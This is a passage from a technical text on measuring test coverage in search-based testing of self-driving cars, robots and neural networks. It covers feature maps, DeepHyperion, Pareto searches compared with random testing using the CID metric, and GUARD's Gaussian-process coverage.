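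Rewarding novelty doesn't always cover much more of the map than random generation does. In *Searching for test data with feature diversity*, Feldt and Poulding (2017) generated arithmetic expressions such as 42+(-7\*910) to test a program that evaluates them, and mapped the expressions by length and number of digits. A hill-climbing search that favoured sparsely filled cells covered 52.7% of the map on average. Random generation took longer but covered 52.2% to 52.5% when the generator kept redrawing the probabilities it used to build expressions. With one fixed set of probabilities, it covered only 39.6%.

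### Counting cells and adding scores

A feature map turns coverage into an objective in two ways. A tester can count the filled cells, or add up the best scores in them:

$$Q(T) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{t \in T \cap c_i} s(t),$$

where $c_1, \dots, c_N$ are the cells, $s(t)$ is the score of test $t$, and an empty cell adds 0. Researchers call this sum the QD-score.

The two measures can give conflicting results. In the map below, a score of 0 means the car stayed in the middle of its lane and 10 means it left the lane.

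| | A: gentle | A: medium | A: sharp | B: gentle | B: medium | B: sharp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few turns | 1 | 2 | 4 | – | – | 8 |
| Some turns | 1 | 3 | – | – | 6 | 10 |
| Many turns | 2 | 3 | – | – | – | 7 |

Set A fills seven of the nine cells and set B fills four, so A has higher coverage. B has the higher total score, 31 to 16, and is the only set with a failure.

The sum also depends on where the scale starts. If an engineer adds 6 to every score, so that the scale runs from 6 to 16, A's sum is 58 and B's is 55. The tests and their order of difficulty are the same, but every filled cell now adds at least 6 points, which favours the set that fills more cells.

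Both measures have diminishing returns as long as no score is negative, because a test adds less if its cell already holds a good one. But the 63% guarantee for greedy selection doesn't apply to MAP-Elites, because it tries random mutations instead of picking the test with the largest gain.

### DeepHyperion's features

*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) was the first to use this kind of search on systems that contain neural networks. One of the two systems it tested was a simulated car steered by a neural network from camera images. The network had learned from an autopilot driving on 30 random roads. The tests were two-lane roads through flat grassland, on a clear day with no other traffic.

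The fitness of a test is the smallest value of $w/2 - d$ during the drive, where $w$ is the width of the lane and $d$ is the distance from the car's centre to the middle of the lane. In a lane 4 m wide, a test where the car strays at most 1.5 m from the middle has a fitness of 0.5, and one where it strays 2.3 m has a fitness of −0.3 and counts as a failure. Lower fitness means worse driving, so DeepHyperion keeps the test with the lowest fitness in each cell.

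To choose the axes, the four researchers looked at 40 random roads, with two people viewing each one, and agreed on three properties that seemed to describe them. They rated another 400 roads on these properties and looked for formulas that matched the ratings.

| Property they rated | Formula | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Smallest radius of any curve | 0.58 |
| Complexity | Number of turns of more than 5° | 0.63 |
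| Orientation | Number of 10° sectors of the compass that the road covers | 0.66 |

These are moderate correlations, so each formula accounts for less than half of the variation in the ratings. For their other system, which recognises handwritten digits, the researchers dropped smoothness because the best formula for it had a correlation of only 0.05.

DeepHyperion also used two measures of driving from earlier research, the standard deviation of the steering angle and the car's average distance from the middle of the lane. The car experiments used five pairs of features, none of which included orientation.

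### What DeepHyperion found

For the car, Zohdinasab and colleagues compared DeepHyperion with DeepJanus, which looks for pairs of similar roads where the car passes on one and fails on the other. Each tool had ten runs of ten hours. DeepHyperion found an average of 140 to 213 failures per run, depending on the features, and DeepJanus found 5.

Many of DeepHyperion's failures were similar. On the map with the two driving measures as axes, its 183 failures fell into 53 cells, which is still ten times as many failing cells as DeepJanus had. DeepHyperion filled 112 cells of this map, and on every map it filled at least 47 more than DeepJanus.

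The failures were also more spread out on four of the five maps. Zohdinasab and colleagues measured spread by averaging the distance from each failing cell to the failing cell furthest from it. One outlier can raise this average a lot. If ten failing cells are next to each other and an eleventh is 20 steps away, the average is around 20, although almost all the failures are in one place.

On the digits, DeepHyperion found at least 1,163 misread images per run. DLFuzz, a tool that changes pixels to raise neuron coverage, found 111.

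These results show that DeepHyperion is better than two other tools at finding varied failures. They don't show how much the map contributes, because DeepHyperion searches for difficult tests and empty cells at the same time, and DeepJanus is designed to locate a boundary, not to collect failures. Zohdinasab and colleagues also didn't compare DeepHyperion with random roads, which have been hard to beat in several of the earlier comparisons. Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues (2021) report in a follow-up, *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems*, that an improved version found significantly more failures for five of six pairs of features.

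A finished map can also help engineers diagnose failures. Zohdinasab and colleagues marked the cells in which more than 80% of tests had failed and the lower end of the confidence interval was above 65%. With a 95% interval, a cell needs at least eight tests to qualify, and if it has only eight, all of them must fail. Two of the maps they show had a clear region of such cells, and both used the car's average distance from the middle of the lane as an axis. A test fails when the car gets too far from the middle of the lane, so these regions partly restate the definition of failure. The map that would show an engineer which roads to worry about, which plots turns against curve radius, had no such region.

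### A robot arm that stops at the wrong bottle

Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, included the random baseline. They tested a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick towards a bottle. The robot predicts which bottle the person wants and helps them reach it. A test consists of the bottles' positions and five sideways errors in the simulated person's path. Its score is the time the robot takes, up to a limit of 10 seconds.

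One of their maps had 2,500 cells, with the distance between two bottles on one axis and the total size of the errors on the other. The table gives averages over five campaigns of 10,000 tests. The last column is the sum of scores divided by the number of filled cells.

| Search | Cells filled | Sum of scores | Time per filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.4% | 7,782 | 6.4 s |
| CMA-ES | 38.9% | 7,422 | 7.6 s |
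| MAP-Elites | 63.0% | 11,216 | 7.1 s |

CMA-ES, which searches only for the slowest test, has the hardest tests per cell but fills the fewest cells. Random testing has a higher total score because it fills more cells, and even an easy test adds several seconds. If two seconds were subtracted from every filled cell, CMA-ES would score higher than random testing, but MAP-Elites would still score much higher than both.

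As with the point moving along a line, sampling the inputs evenly leaves gaps in the map. Each of the five errors is between −5 and 5 cm, and the map uses the square root of the sum of their squares, which ranges from 0 to about 11 cm. This figure is below 1 cm in only about one random test in 19,000, because all five errors have to be small, so a campaign of 10,000 random tests would probably include no user this accurate.

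The most surprising failure involved users who made almost no error. If one bottle stood closely behind the other and the user wanted the one at the back, the robot stopped at the front bottle and stayed there. Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to a term in the software's estimate of the cost of reaching each bottle. When they removed that term, the robot reached the right bottle. They also reproduced some of the scenarios on a real robot.

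Neither axis recorded whether the bottles were in line. The map showed only that some accurate users had failed, so Fontaine and Nikolaidis had to replay those tests to find out why. They suggest adding a measure of alignment as an axis and running the search again.

### Comparing simulators cell by cell

Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, used DeepHyperion's maps to compare simulators. They ran DeepHyperion in two general-purpose simulators on six lane-keeping networks, then ran the roads from each simulator in the other. This gave 10,260 generated tests, which they mapped by number of turns and curvature. For each cell, they multiplied the failure rates from the two simulators and checked how well the product matched results from a third simulator that closely reproduces a real 1:16-scale car.

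In one cell, roads with three turns made a network fail in one simulator but not in the other. The product was therefore zero, which matched the third simulator, where the network didn't fail on these roads. Over whole maps, the benefit was less clear. The product's correlation with the third simulator ranged from 0.42 to 0.71. This was 0.005 to 0.066 higher than that of the better single simulator for four of the six networks, but 0.033 and 0.071 lower for the other two.

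Multiplying the rates also hides any failure that only one simulator can reproduce. And if both simulators have a failure rate of 50%, the product is 25%, even though they agree.

Researchers still use these maps. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) uses one after the search to tell failures apart, with cells that span 0.04 units of curvature. Its procedure then selects failing roads from each failing cell and runs them several times, because simulators can give different results for the same road. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) applies the idea to terrain for walking robots, and describes newer versions of MAP-Elites that use CMA-ES to reduce the heavy computation. The tests can also be text, such as prompts for a language model.

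### Cells that nobody can fill

According to Mouret and Clune, a cell may stay empty because no test with those features exists or because the search failed to find one. Testers often don't know how many cells they could fill, just as they often don't know how many states of a hybrid system are reachable.

Feldt and Poulding's map of arithmetic expressions has 1,152 cells. Every expression contains at least one operator, so it can't consist only of digits, which rules out 276 cells and leaves 876. Their best search, a long one, filled 651 of these. Nobody knows how many of the other 225 can be filled.

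| Total used | Coverage of the best search |
|---|---|
| All cells | 56.5% |
| Cells not ruled out by the digit limit | 74.3% |
| Cells that any search has filled | 100% |

Mouret and Clune use the total in the last row, and Feldt and Poulding suggest it as an option. This total avoids penalising a search for leaving impossible cells empty, but it treats every cell that nobody has reached as impossible. It also changes whenever a search fills a cell that nobody had reached before. If a better search filled 700 cells, the coverage of the old one would drop from 100% to 93%.

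DeepHyperion's map grows during the search, which has a similar effect. Zohdinasab and colleagues give the example of a first test at position (2, 3) and a second at (5, 1). The second test expands the map from one cell to 12, so finding something new lowers the share of filled cells from 100% to 17%. For their final comparison, they divided each feature into at most 25 intervals between the lowest and highest values that any tool had produced. One extreme road can therefore widen all the intervals and merge cells.

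The percentage of the map that is filled also depends on the size of the cells. A hundred tests can fill all of a 10 by 10 map, but at most a quarter of a 20 by 20 map and 1% of a 100 by 100 map. The 112 cells that DeepHyperion filled with the two driving measures are about 18% of a 25 by 25 map, but an unknown number of the other cells may be impossible to fill.

### Choosing features by how well they explain failures

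DeepHyperion's axes are the properties that four people noticed when looking at roads. Instance space analysis instead starts with many features and picks those that best explain which tests fail. Neelofar and Aleti used this analysis for their coverage measures, called TISA (test suite instance space adequacy).

Their method groups similar features, tries combinations with one feature from each group, and keeps the combination that best predicts the outcomes. It then gives every test a position on a flat map by solving

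$$\min_{A, B, C}\ \|F - BZ\|^2 + \|Y - CZ\|^2 \quad \text{with} \quad Z = AF.$$

$F$ contains the features of the tests, $Y$ their outcomes and $Z$ their positions. The two terms are small if a test's position is enough to recover its features and predict its outcome. As a result, failing tests tend to end up on one side of the map.

Coverage is the area that the tests occupy as a share of the area they could occupy. To estimate the area they could occupy, the method takes every combination of highest and lowest feature values and drops those that contradict a strong correlation. For example, if sharp turns and low speeds nearly always occur together in the existing tests, it drops the combination of sharp turns and high speed. This removes impossible cells but may also remove rare and dangerous situations that the tests have missed. The method also ignores isolated tests when it measures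 the occupied area, so a single unusual test does not increase coverage.

Neelofar and Aleti drew 30 samples of 2,500 tests from each of two large collections, with between 5% and 75% of the tests failing. Coverage correlated only moderately with the number of failures, and the correlation wasn't statistically significant. The total occupied area hardly correlated with failures at all. They report a strong correlation for the area in which failing tests outnumber passing ones. Sample size can't explain this correlation, since all the samples were the same size, but putting more failures into a sample tends to enlarge that area anyway. Testers also can't compute the area until they know which tests fail.

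Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics*, applied instance space analysis to 6,122 lane-keeping tests, half of them failures. They started with 200 features and ended up with ten, five for the road and five for the driving. A model using these features predicted failures in new tests with the following F1 scores:

| Features | F1 score |
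|---|---|
| Driving only | 0.783 |
| Road only | 0.889 |
| Both | 0.936 |

Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues present this as a way to predict results without running the tests. But only the road features are available before a run, so the relevant score for choosing new tests is 0.889.

A feature that predicts failure isn't always a useful axis. The strongest predictor was road length, with a correlation of −0.71, so tests on shorter roads failed more often. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues say that length doesn't directly affect the driving, and it may reflect how the three road generators work. Another of the ten features was the car's highest altitude, which apparently matters because the car tilts in fast, sharp turns. The axes of the final map are weighted sums of all ten features, which are harder to interpret than the number of turns.

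The selection also depends on the failures that testers already know about. The 6,122 tests didn't vary the weather, so the analysis couldn't have selected a weather feature, even if the car drives badly in fog. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues warn that a different car, simulator or definition of failure may lead to different features. If engineers update the car's software and repeat the analysis, the new map may have different axes, in which case they can't compare its coverage with the old map's.

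## Automated valet parking: does searching for the worst case cover the failures?

DeepHyperion looks for the hardest test in every cell of a map. Many other searches look only for the hardest tests overall, and some engineers want to base safety arguments on the results. Hauer and Holzmüller (2019), in *Szenario-Optimierung für die Absicherung von automatisierten und autonomen Fahrsystemen*, propose searching each logical scenario, such as a lane change, for the concrete scenario in which the car behaves worst. If the car stays within safe limits there, they assume it does so throughout the logical scenario.

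Searching for the worst case covers the failures only if the search finds the true worst case and a car that copes with it also copes with everything milder. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that five of eight open autopilots don't behave this consistently, so passing the most critical tests doesn't show that they would pass easier ones.

If the car fails in the worst case, that case may reveal little about the rest of the failure region. Suppose a car hits fast walkers because it detects them too late, and slow walkers because it predicts their path wrongly. A search that returns only fast walkers leads engineers to only one of the two faults. In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* (2024), Sorokin, Safin and Nejati measured how much of the failure region is covered by searches for the worst case.

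### A pedestrian in a car park

They tested an industrial valet parking system, which drives a car along a planned path to a free parking space and detects obstacles with a laser scanner. In the simulated scenario, a pedestrian steps out from behind an object and crosses the car's path from the right. Three parameters vary:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 0.3 to 3 m/s |
| Speed of the pedestrian | 0.5 to 2 m/s |
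| Time before the pedestrian starts walking | 0 to 5 s |

The search minimises two fitness functions. The first is a distance score, which falls as the pedestrian gets closer to the car, especially in front of it. The second is the car's speed when the two are closest, negated so that higher speeds score lower. Speed is included because a car that has stopped next to a pedestrian is not dangerous.

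Sorokin and colleagues used three test oracles. Each stricter definition of failure leaves a smaller failure region.

| Failure region | Distance score below | Car faster than | Share of the scenario space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | −0.7 | 1 m/s | 3.6% |
| Medium | −0.8 | 2 m/s | 0.6% |
| Small | −0.9 | 2 m/s | 0.4% |

The shares come from a grid with 25 values per parameter. Running all 15,625 combinations took about 43 hours, and 558, 90 and 62 of them failed under the three oracles.

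### Pareto optimisation, NSGA-II and OMOPSO

With two fitness functions, one test can have the smaller gap and another the higher speed. Pareto optimisation handles this by comparing tests on both at once. Test $x$ dominates test $x'$ if it is at least as good for the search on every fitness function and better on at least one:

$$f_i(x) \le f_i(x') \text{ for all } i, \quad \text{and} \quad f_j(x) < f_j(x') \text{ for some } j.$$

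A test is Pareto-optimal if no other test dominates it. The fitness values of all Pareto-optimal tests form the Pareto front. Here is a made-up example with gaps in metres:

| Test | Smallest gap | Speed at that moment | On the front? | Fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 m | 0.5 m/s | Yes | No |
| B | 0.5 m | 2.0 m/s | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.6 m | 1.5 m/s | No | Yes |
| D | 1.0 m | 2.5 m/s | Yes | No |

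A test fails here if the gap is below 0.7 m and the speed is above 1 m/s. B has a smaller gap and a higher speed than C, so B dominates C, and C is not on the front even though it is a failure. A and D are on the front but pass.

NSGA-II is a genetic algorithm that many researchers use for this kind of search. In the parking experiment, it worked with a population of 40 tests:

1. Spread 40 starting tests over the scenario space and run them.
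2. Pick parents from the population, favouring those with better fitness.
3. Mix the parameter values of two parents and make small random changes.
4. Run the 40 new tests.
5. Keep the best 40 of the old and new tests. Those that no other test dominates come first, followed by those that only the first group dominates, and so on. If a group is too large to fit, prefer tests whose fitness values differ most from those of their neighbours.
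6. Repeat steps 2 to 5. With the starting tests, 50 generations make 2,000 runs.

The preference in step 5 spreads the tests out by their results rather than their parameters. A slow pedestrian who starts early and a fast one who starts late might produce the same gap at the same speed. NSGA-II then does not favour keeping both tests, even though they are far apart in the scenario space.

OMOPSO moves a swarm of 40 tests through the scenario space instead. Each test has a direction and speed, which the algorithm adjusts to steer it towards good tests found so far. An inertia weight determines how strongly each test keeps to its previous course. Sorokin and colleagues lowered this weight over time, so that the swarm first explored and then settled. They also let tests bounce off the edges of the space, because tests that stopped at an edge tended to get stuck there.

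### A curve through an area

Sorokin and colleagues argue that a Pareto search can't cover a failure region well. With two fitness functions, failing results fill an area on a plot of gap against speed, but the Pareto front is at most a curve, because a small step from any point inside the area leads to a result that is worse for the car in both respects. In general, $m$ fitness functions give a failure region with $m$ dimensions and a front with at most $m - 1$. They say the same holds in the scenario space, where $n$ parameters give a failure region with $n$ dimensions and the Pareto-optimal tests fill at most $n - 1$.

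This is true of results but not always of scenarios. Suppose only the pedestrian's speed and starting time vary, and the car drives at 2 m/s unless it brakes. Every collision without braking has the same result, a gap of zero at a car speed of 2 m/s, and no result is worse. All these collisions are Pareto-optimal, and they can fill a two-dimensional part of the scenario space. The argument excludes cases with redundant parameters or fitness functions, but this example has neither.

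The dimension of a set of tests also doesn't determine how far a failure is from the nearest test. A line along the middle of a narrow strip has no area, yet every point in the strip is close to it. Any finite set of tests, including a random one, has dimension zero because it consists of isolated points, but it can still cover an area well.

Finally, the argument is about the tests a search converges on, while the experiment counts every failure from all 50 generations. That suits a tester, who would keep all the failures, but it means the experiment measures where the search runs its tests throughout. NSGA-II could converge to a thin front and still cover the failure region if its earlier tests were spread widely enough.

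### Coverage Inverted Distance

Measuring how much of a failure region the tests cover requires knowing where the region is. Sorokin and colleagues use the failing runs from the grid as a reference set $Z$. If $A$ is the set of failures that a search has found, its Coverage Inverted Distance (CID) is the average distance from each reference point to the nearest test in $A$:

$$\mathrm{CID}(A, Z) = \frac{1}{|Z|} \sum_{z \in Z} \min_{a \in A} \lVert z - a \rVert.$$

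A lower CID means better coverage. Suppose the known failing points are 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line. With tests at 1 and 2, the distances are 0, 0, 1 and 2, so CID is 0.75. With tests at 1.5 and 3.5, every distance is 0.5, so CID is 0.5. The second pair covers the region better, although neither test matches a known failing point.

Nabhan and colleagues had used a similar measure in 2019, the share of failing grid points with a test within a fixed distance. The result depends on the distance chosen. With a limit of 0.5, the tests at 1.5 and 3.5 cover all four points, while those at 1 and 2 cover only two. With a limit of 0.4, the tests at 1.5 and 3.5 cover none.

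Other researchers average the distances between the failing tests themselves, which can give a higher score to tests that leave gaps. Tests at 0, 0, 10 and 10 are 6.7 apart on average, while tests at 0, 3.3, 6.7 and 10 are only 5.6 apart. Earlier studies may disagree partly because they used different measures. Sorokin and colleagues cite one study in which a genetic algorithm produced more diverse tests than random search, measured by average distance, and another in which random search produced more diverse tests than NSGA-II, measured by similarity.

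CID is an average, so it can be low even when the tests miss a small failure region. If 98 of 100 failing points coincide with tests and the other two are at a distance of 1 from the nearest test, CID is 0.02. A failure region that fits between the grid points doesn't affect CID at all. Unless the tester rescales the parameters, one second of waiting also counts as much as 1 m/s of walking speed.

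Unlike dispersion, CID has diminishing returns. But testers can't use it to choose tests, because they would need to know the failures in advance. Sorokin and colleagues intend it only for comparing search algorithms.

### More failures, worse coverage

Each search had 2,000 runs, and Sorokin and colleagues repeated it ten times. The table shows the average CID for the three failure regions, along with the number of failures in one example run.

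| Search | CID, large | CID, medium | CID, small | Failures, large | Failures, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.073 | 0.171 | 0.272 | 89 | 10 |
| NSGA-II | 0.231 | 0.338 | 0.438 | 429 | 111 |
| OMOPSO | 0.106 | 0.326 | 0.451 | 57 | 5 |
| NSGA-II with diversity | 0.153 | 0.243 | 0.313 | 137 | 69 |

For the large region, NSGA-II found nearly five times as many failures as random search, but the known failing points were on average three times as far from the nearest failure it found as from the nearest one random search found. Plots show that this is because the NSGA-II failures form a tight cluster. Random tests are spread evenly over the whole space, so the ones that fail are also spread evenly over the failure region.

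With three parameters, the distance to the nearest test shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of tests. If the 429 failures had been as evenly spread as the 89 random ones, NSGA-II would have had a CID of about 0.04 rather than 0.23.

OMOPSO spread its failures more widely than NSGA-II for the large region, but it covered the region less well than random search and, in the example runs, found fewer failures.

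The second system was a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. The searches changed the shape of a handwritten 5 by moving points on the curve that describes it. One fitness function was the network's confidence in "5" minus its highest confidence in any other digit, and the other was the brightness of the image. A test failed if the confidence difference was below −0.5, −0.7 or −0.95, depending on the oracle. Sorokin and colleagues used 20 images and 1,000 runs per search.

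Random search again covered the failures better than NSGA-II or OMOPSO. A random run had a lower CID than a run of either algorithm in about 98% of pairings. But this was an easy problem for random search, since 18% to 27% of the tests in the reference grid failed. The oracle also did not use brightness, so searching for dim images may have led NSGA-II and OMOPSO away from the failures.

Two algorithms, two systems and three oracles give 12 comparisons with random search. Random search was significantly better in 11 of them. The exception was NSGA-II on the small parking region, where the difference could be due to chance.

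### Adding diversity

Sorokin and colleagues then added novelty to NSGA-II as a third fitness function and replaced the most dominated tests in each generation with random ones. A researcher who wanted variety from a Pareto search would probably try something like this first.

The changes closed 49%, 57% and 75% of the gap between NSGA-II and random search for the large, medium and small parking regions. The average across both systems was 52.1%. Random search still had the lowest CID in every case, but its lead was no longer statistically significant for the medium and small parking regions. The diverse version also found far fewer failures than ordinary NSGA-II, with 137 compared to 429 in the example run.

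Some of the improvement may come from the random tests. The two changes were tested only together, so the results don't show whether rewarding novelty helped.

The study left out searches that don't use Pareto optimisation, such as DeepHyperion, so it doesn't show whether a search designed to fill a map would cover the failures better than random tests. It also didn't compare against a regular grid, although one with 12 values per parameter needs only 1,728 runs and would have fitted within the budget.

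### The cost of knowing where the failures are

The reference grid for the parking system took almost eight times as many runs as a single search. A tester who can run that many doesn't need the search, because the grid finds 558 failures and shows where they are.

Adding parameters quickly makes such a grid impractical. At the same speed, a grid with 25 values per parameter would take about 45 days for four parameters and about three years for five. Sorokin and colleagues suggest using a fast approximation of the system instead, or comparing algorithms on mathematical test functions whose failures are quick to compute. If the approximation misplaces the system's failures, the coverage figure will also be wrong.

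They checked the parking results against five reference sets, which differed in size and in how their points were placed. Random search had the lowest CID with all five. The order of the other algorithms varied more between sets. For the medium region, NSGA-II was ahead of OMOPSO with the two sets of 1,000 runs and slightly behind with the three larger ones. Only about 0.6% of the space fails under this oracle, so 1,000 runs contain about six failing points, too few to describe the region's shape.

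Later studies usually do without a grid. They pool the failures from all the methods they compare, group similar failures into clusters, and count the clusters in which each method has at least one failure. *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (2026) scores its entries this way. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, do the same for a car that has to brake for a crossing pedestrian. They used NSGA-II throughout and varied only how they evaluated each test:

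| Evaluation | Failures per campaign | Clusters covered |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, fast simulator | 17 | 23% |
| Detailed simulator | 76 | 60% |
| Detailed simulator, skipped if a model confidently predicts the fitness | 164 | 11% |
| Simple simulator if a model expects it to agree with the detailed one, otherwise detailed | 247 | 94% |

The third row again shows many failures but poor coverage. Predicting fitness more than doubled the number of failures compared with using the detailed simulator alone, but most of them must have been alike. The last row shows that a faster search can also improve both the number of failures and the coverage.

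Clusters are practical to compute, but they leave out failures that every method misses. All four methods rely on NSGA-II. If it tends to miss part of the failure region, there may be no cluster for that part, and a method could reach 100% without testing it. The comparison included no random search, which could have filled such gaps.

### A surgical robot with seven kinds of failure

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds*, did include random search. They tested a robot that withdraws a needle from an eye through a fixed entry point. Each test sets two angles and the depth of the needle, and it fails mainly if the tip enters forbidden tissue. They divided possible starting positions into 5,075 cells and distinguished seven kinds of failure by the route the tip took before the first violation.

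| Strategy | Tests | Cells visited | Failures | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4 × 4,603 | 52% per run | 624 | 6 |
| One test per cell | 5,075 | 100% | 458 | 3 |
| Genetic search | 4 × 4,603 | 12% per run | 16,477 | 7 |

The genetic search visited the fewest cells but found every kind of failure. This doesn't contradict the parking results, because the cells cover all starting positions, not just those that lead to failures, and failures of different kinds can start close together. Its lead over random search is also tiny, since the seventh kind of failure occurred only once. The genetic search also had an advantage because Jiang and colleagues had supplied it with information about where earlier tests had found risks.

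Visiting every cell revealed only three kinds of failure, partly because tests in the same cell can fail in different ways or not fail at all. This strategy also used fewer tests. The kinds it missed came up at most five times in 18,412 random tests, so about 5,000 tests could easily miss them by chance.

The choice of parameters mattered more than the choice of search. When Jiang and colleagues described the starting position by the coordinates of the needle's tip instead of by angles and depth, random search found 943 failures, all of the same kind, and the genetic search found only two kinds.

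### Rare failures

The coverage results favour random search partly because the failures weren't very rare. Even the small parking region fills 0.4% of the space, so 2,000 random tests hit it about eight times on average. If a failure region filled only one part in 100,000, those tests would have a 2% chance of hitting it. A guided search can still approach such a region step by step, provided that the fitness improves on the way.

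The parking data hint at such a reversal. NSGA-II's CID was 3.2 times that of random search for the large region, 2.0 times for the medium one and 1.6 times for the small one. But even the small region was too large to show whether the guided search would eventually outperform random search.

NSGA-II did find its first failure sooner. For the small region, it needed 3.4 iterations on average, compared with 10 for random search. The figures for the large region, 1.5 and 5, are harder to interpret. If an iteration is 40 tests, about 77% of random batches should contain a failure, which would give an average of 1.3 iterations rather than 5. NSGA-II also starts with 40 tests spread over the space, so many of its early failures probably came from this sample, before earlier results began to guide the choice of tests.

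Other experiments support guided search when the aim is to find faults in limited time. In *SafePlanner* (2026), the guided tool found ten distinct bugs in driving software, while random inputs found four. Random testing found nothing new after the first three hours of the seven-hour experiment, but the guided tool kept finding bugs throughout. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), guided search also found more failures than random and combinatorial testing in most configurations.

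A Pareto search is also useful if the tester wants the front itself. *TESTNAV* (2026) looks for disturbances that reduce a system's performance a lot while changing its input as little as possible. The front shows how much each level of disturbance can reduce performance. In one setting, the Pareto search scored 0.704 on a measure of how quickly it recovered the front, compared with 0.510 for random search.

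More failures do not necessarily mean more variety, though. In *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (2025), tools had to pick promising tests for self-driving cars from existing collections. About 80% of the tests chosen by the best tool failed, compared with 38% of those chosen at random, but there was no clear difference in diversity.

Random testing and search can also find different faults. *Search-based Testing of Simulink Models with Requirements Tables* (2025) compared random inputs with simulated annealing on models of control systems. On one model, both methods found a failure in all ten runs, but the failures violated different requirements. On a problem with rarer failures, simulated annealing succeeded in eight of ten runs and random testing in seven, a difference that could easily be chance.

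Random tests have another advantage when they find no failures. Jiang and colleagues ran 4,603 tests per run because, if that many independent random tests all pass, a tester can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1% for inputs drawn in the same way ($0.999^{4603} \approx 0.01$). This calculation doesn't apply to a guided search, which chooses each test based on earlier results, so 4,603 passes may only mean that the search missed the inputs that cause failures.

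## GUARD: covering the space with confident predictions

A long run of passing random tests puts an upper bound on the overall failure rate, but it doesn't show where any remaining failures are. Testing a full grid does show this, but takes 15,625 runs for the three parameters of the parking system. *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tu, Suo and colleagues, 2023) introduces GUARD, a framework developed at the self-driving company Waabi that aims to find where a system passes and fails with far fewer runs. GUARD fits a statistical model to the tests so far and predicts the outcome of every other concrete scenario. A scenario counts as covered if the prediction is confident enough, even if nobody has run it.

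### Predicting a test that nobody has run

Each simulation returns a number $f(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the list of scenario parameters. Tu and colleagues use the smallest distance between the car and another road user as this number, and a test passes if it is at least $\gamma = 1.0$ m. A grid treats all tests in a cell as equal and tests in different cells as unrelated. GUARD instead assumes that similar scenarios give similar distances, and that this similarity fades gradually as the parameters move apart.

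The model is a Gaussian process, which gives each scenario a bell curve of likely results with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A test narrows the curve at its own position and, to a lesser extent, around it. After a single noise-free test with result $y$, the prediction for another scenario is

$$\mu = r\,y, \qquad \sigma = s\sqrt{1 - r^2}.$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation before any tests, and $r$ is the correlation between the two scenarios, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With many tests, the same calculation uses matrices:

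$$\mu(\theta) = k^T (K + \varepsilon^2 I)^{-1} Y, \qquad \sigma^2(\theta) = k(\theta,\theta) - k^T (K + \varepsilon^2 I)^{-1} k,$$

where $Y$ contains the results, $K$ the covariances between the tests, $k$ the covariances between the tests and the new scenario, and $\varepsilon$ the noise.

Suppose $s$ is 1 m and one test left a gap of 2 m. For a scenario with a correlation of 0.8, the model predicts a gap of 1.6 m with an uncertainty of 0.6 m. The chance of passing is

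$$P(f \ge \gamma) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - \gamma}{\sigma}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.6 - 1.0}{0.6}\right) = \Phi(1) = 84.1\%,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations above its mean. If the tester demands 95% confidence, the outcome stays unknown. If tests closer by reduce the uncertainty to 0.3 m and the prediction remains 1.6 m, the chance rises to $\Phi(2) = 97.7\%$, and the scenario joins the pass region.

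For a confidence threshold $\alpha$, the pass region $\mathcal{P}$ contains every scenario with a chance of passing of at least $\alpha$, and the fail region $\mathcal{F}$ every scenario with a chance of failing of at least $\alpha$. The rest of the space $\Theta$ is unknown. Coverage is the share of the space in the first two regions:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|\mathcal{P} \cup \mathcal{F}|}{|\Theta|}.$$

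A new test can lower this figure. If a test near the 84.1% scenario returns a smaller gap than expected, the scenario's prediction might change to 1.1 m with an uncertainty of 0.3 m. The chance of passing is then 63%, so at a threshold of 70% the scenario goes from covered to unknown, even though the tester has learned something. Because the figure can fall, the 63% guarantee for greedy selection doesn't apply.

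### Choosing the next test

GUARD spends its budget as follows:

1. Rescale every parameter to run from 0 to 1.
2. Run 200 tests, each at the point where $\sigma$ is currently largest.
3. Fit the model's settings to the results, including how quickly correlation fades along each parameter.
4. Run the test with the highest value of $\beta\sigma - |\mu - \gamma|$ and update the model.
5. Repeat step 4 until the budget of 1,000 tests runs out, refitting the settings every 50 tests.
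6. Divide the space into pass, fail and unknown regions.

The Straddle rule in step 4 favours scenarios with uncertain outcomes and scenarios with predictions close to the pass limit. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. The table applies the rule to four made-up scenarios.

| Scenario | Predicted gap | Uncertainty | Likelier outcome | Confidence | Score, $\beta = 0.5$ | Score, $\beta = 2$ |
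|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 m | 0.3 m | Pass | 97.7% | −0.45 | 0.00 |
| B | 1.6 m | 0.6 m | Pass | 84.1% | −0.30 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.7 m | 0.5 m | Fail | 72.6% | −0.05 | 0.70 |
| D | 1.1 m | 0.3 m | Pass | 63.1% | 0.05 | 0.50 |

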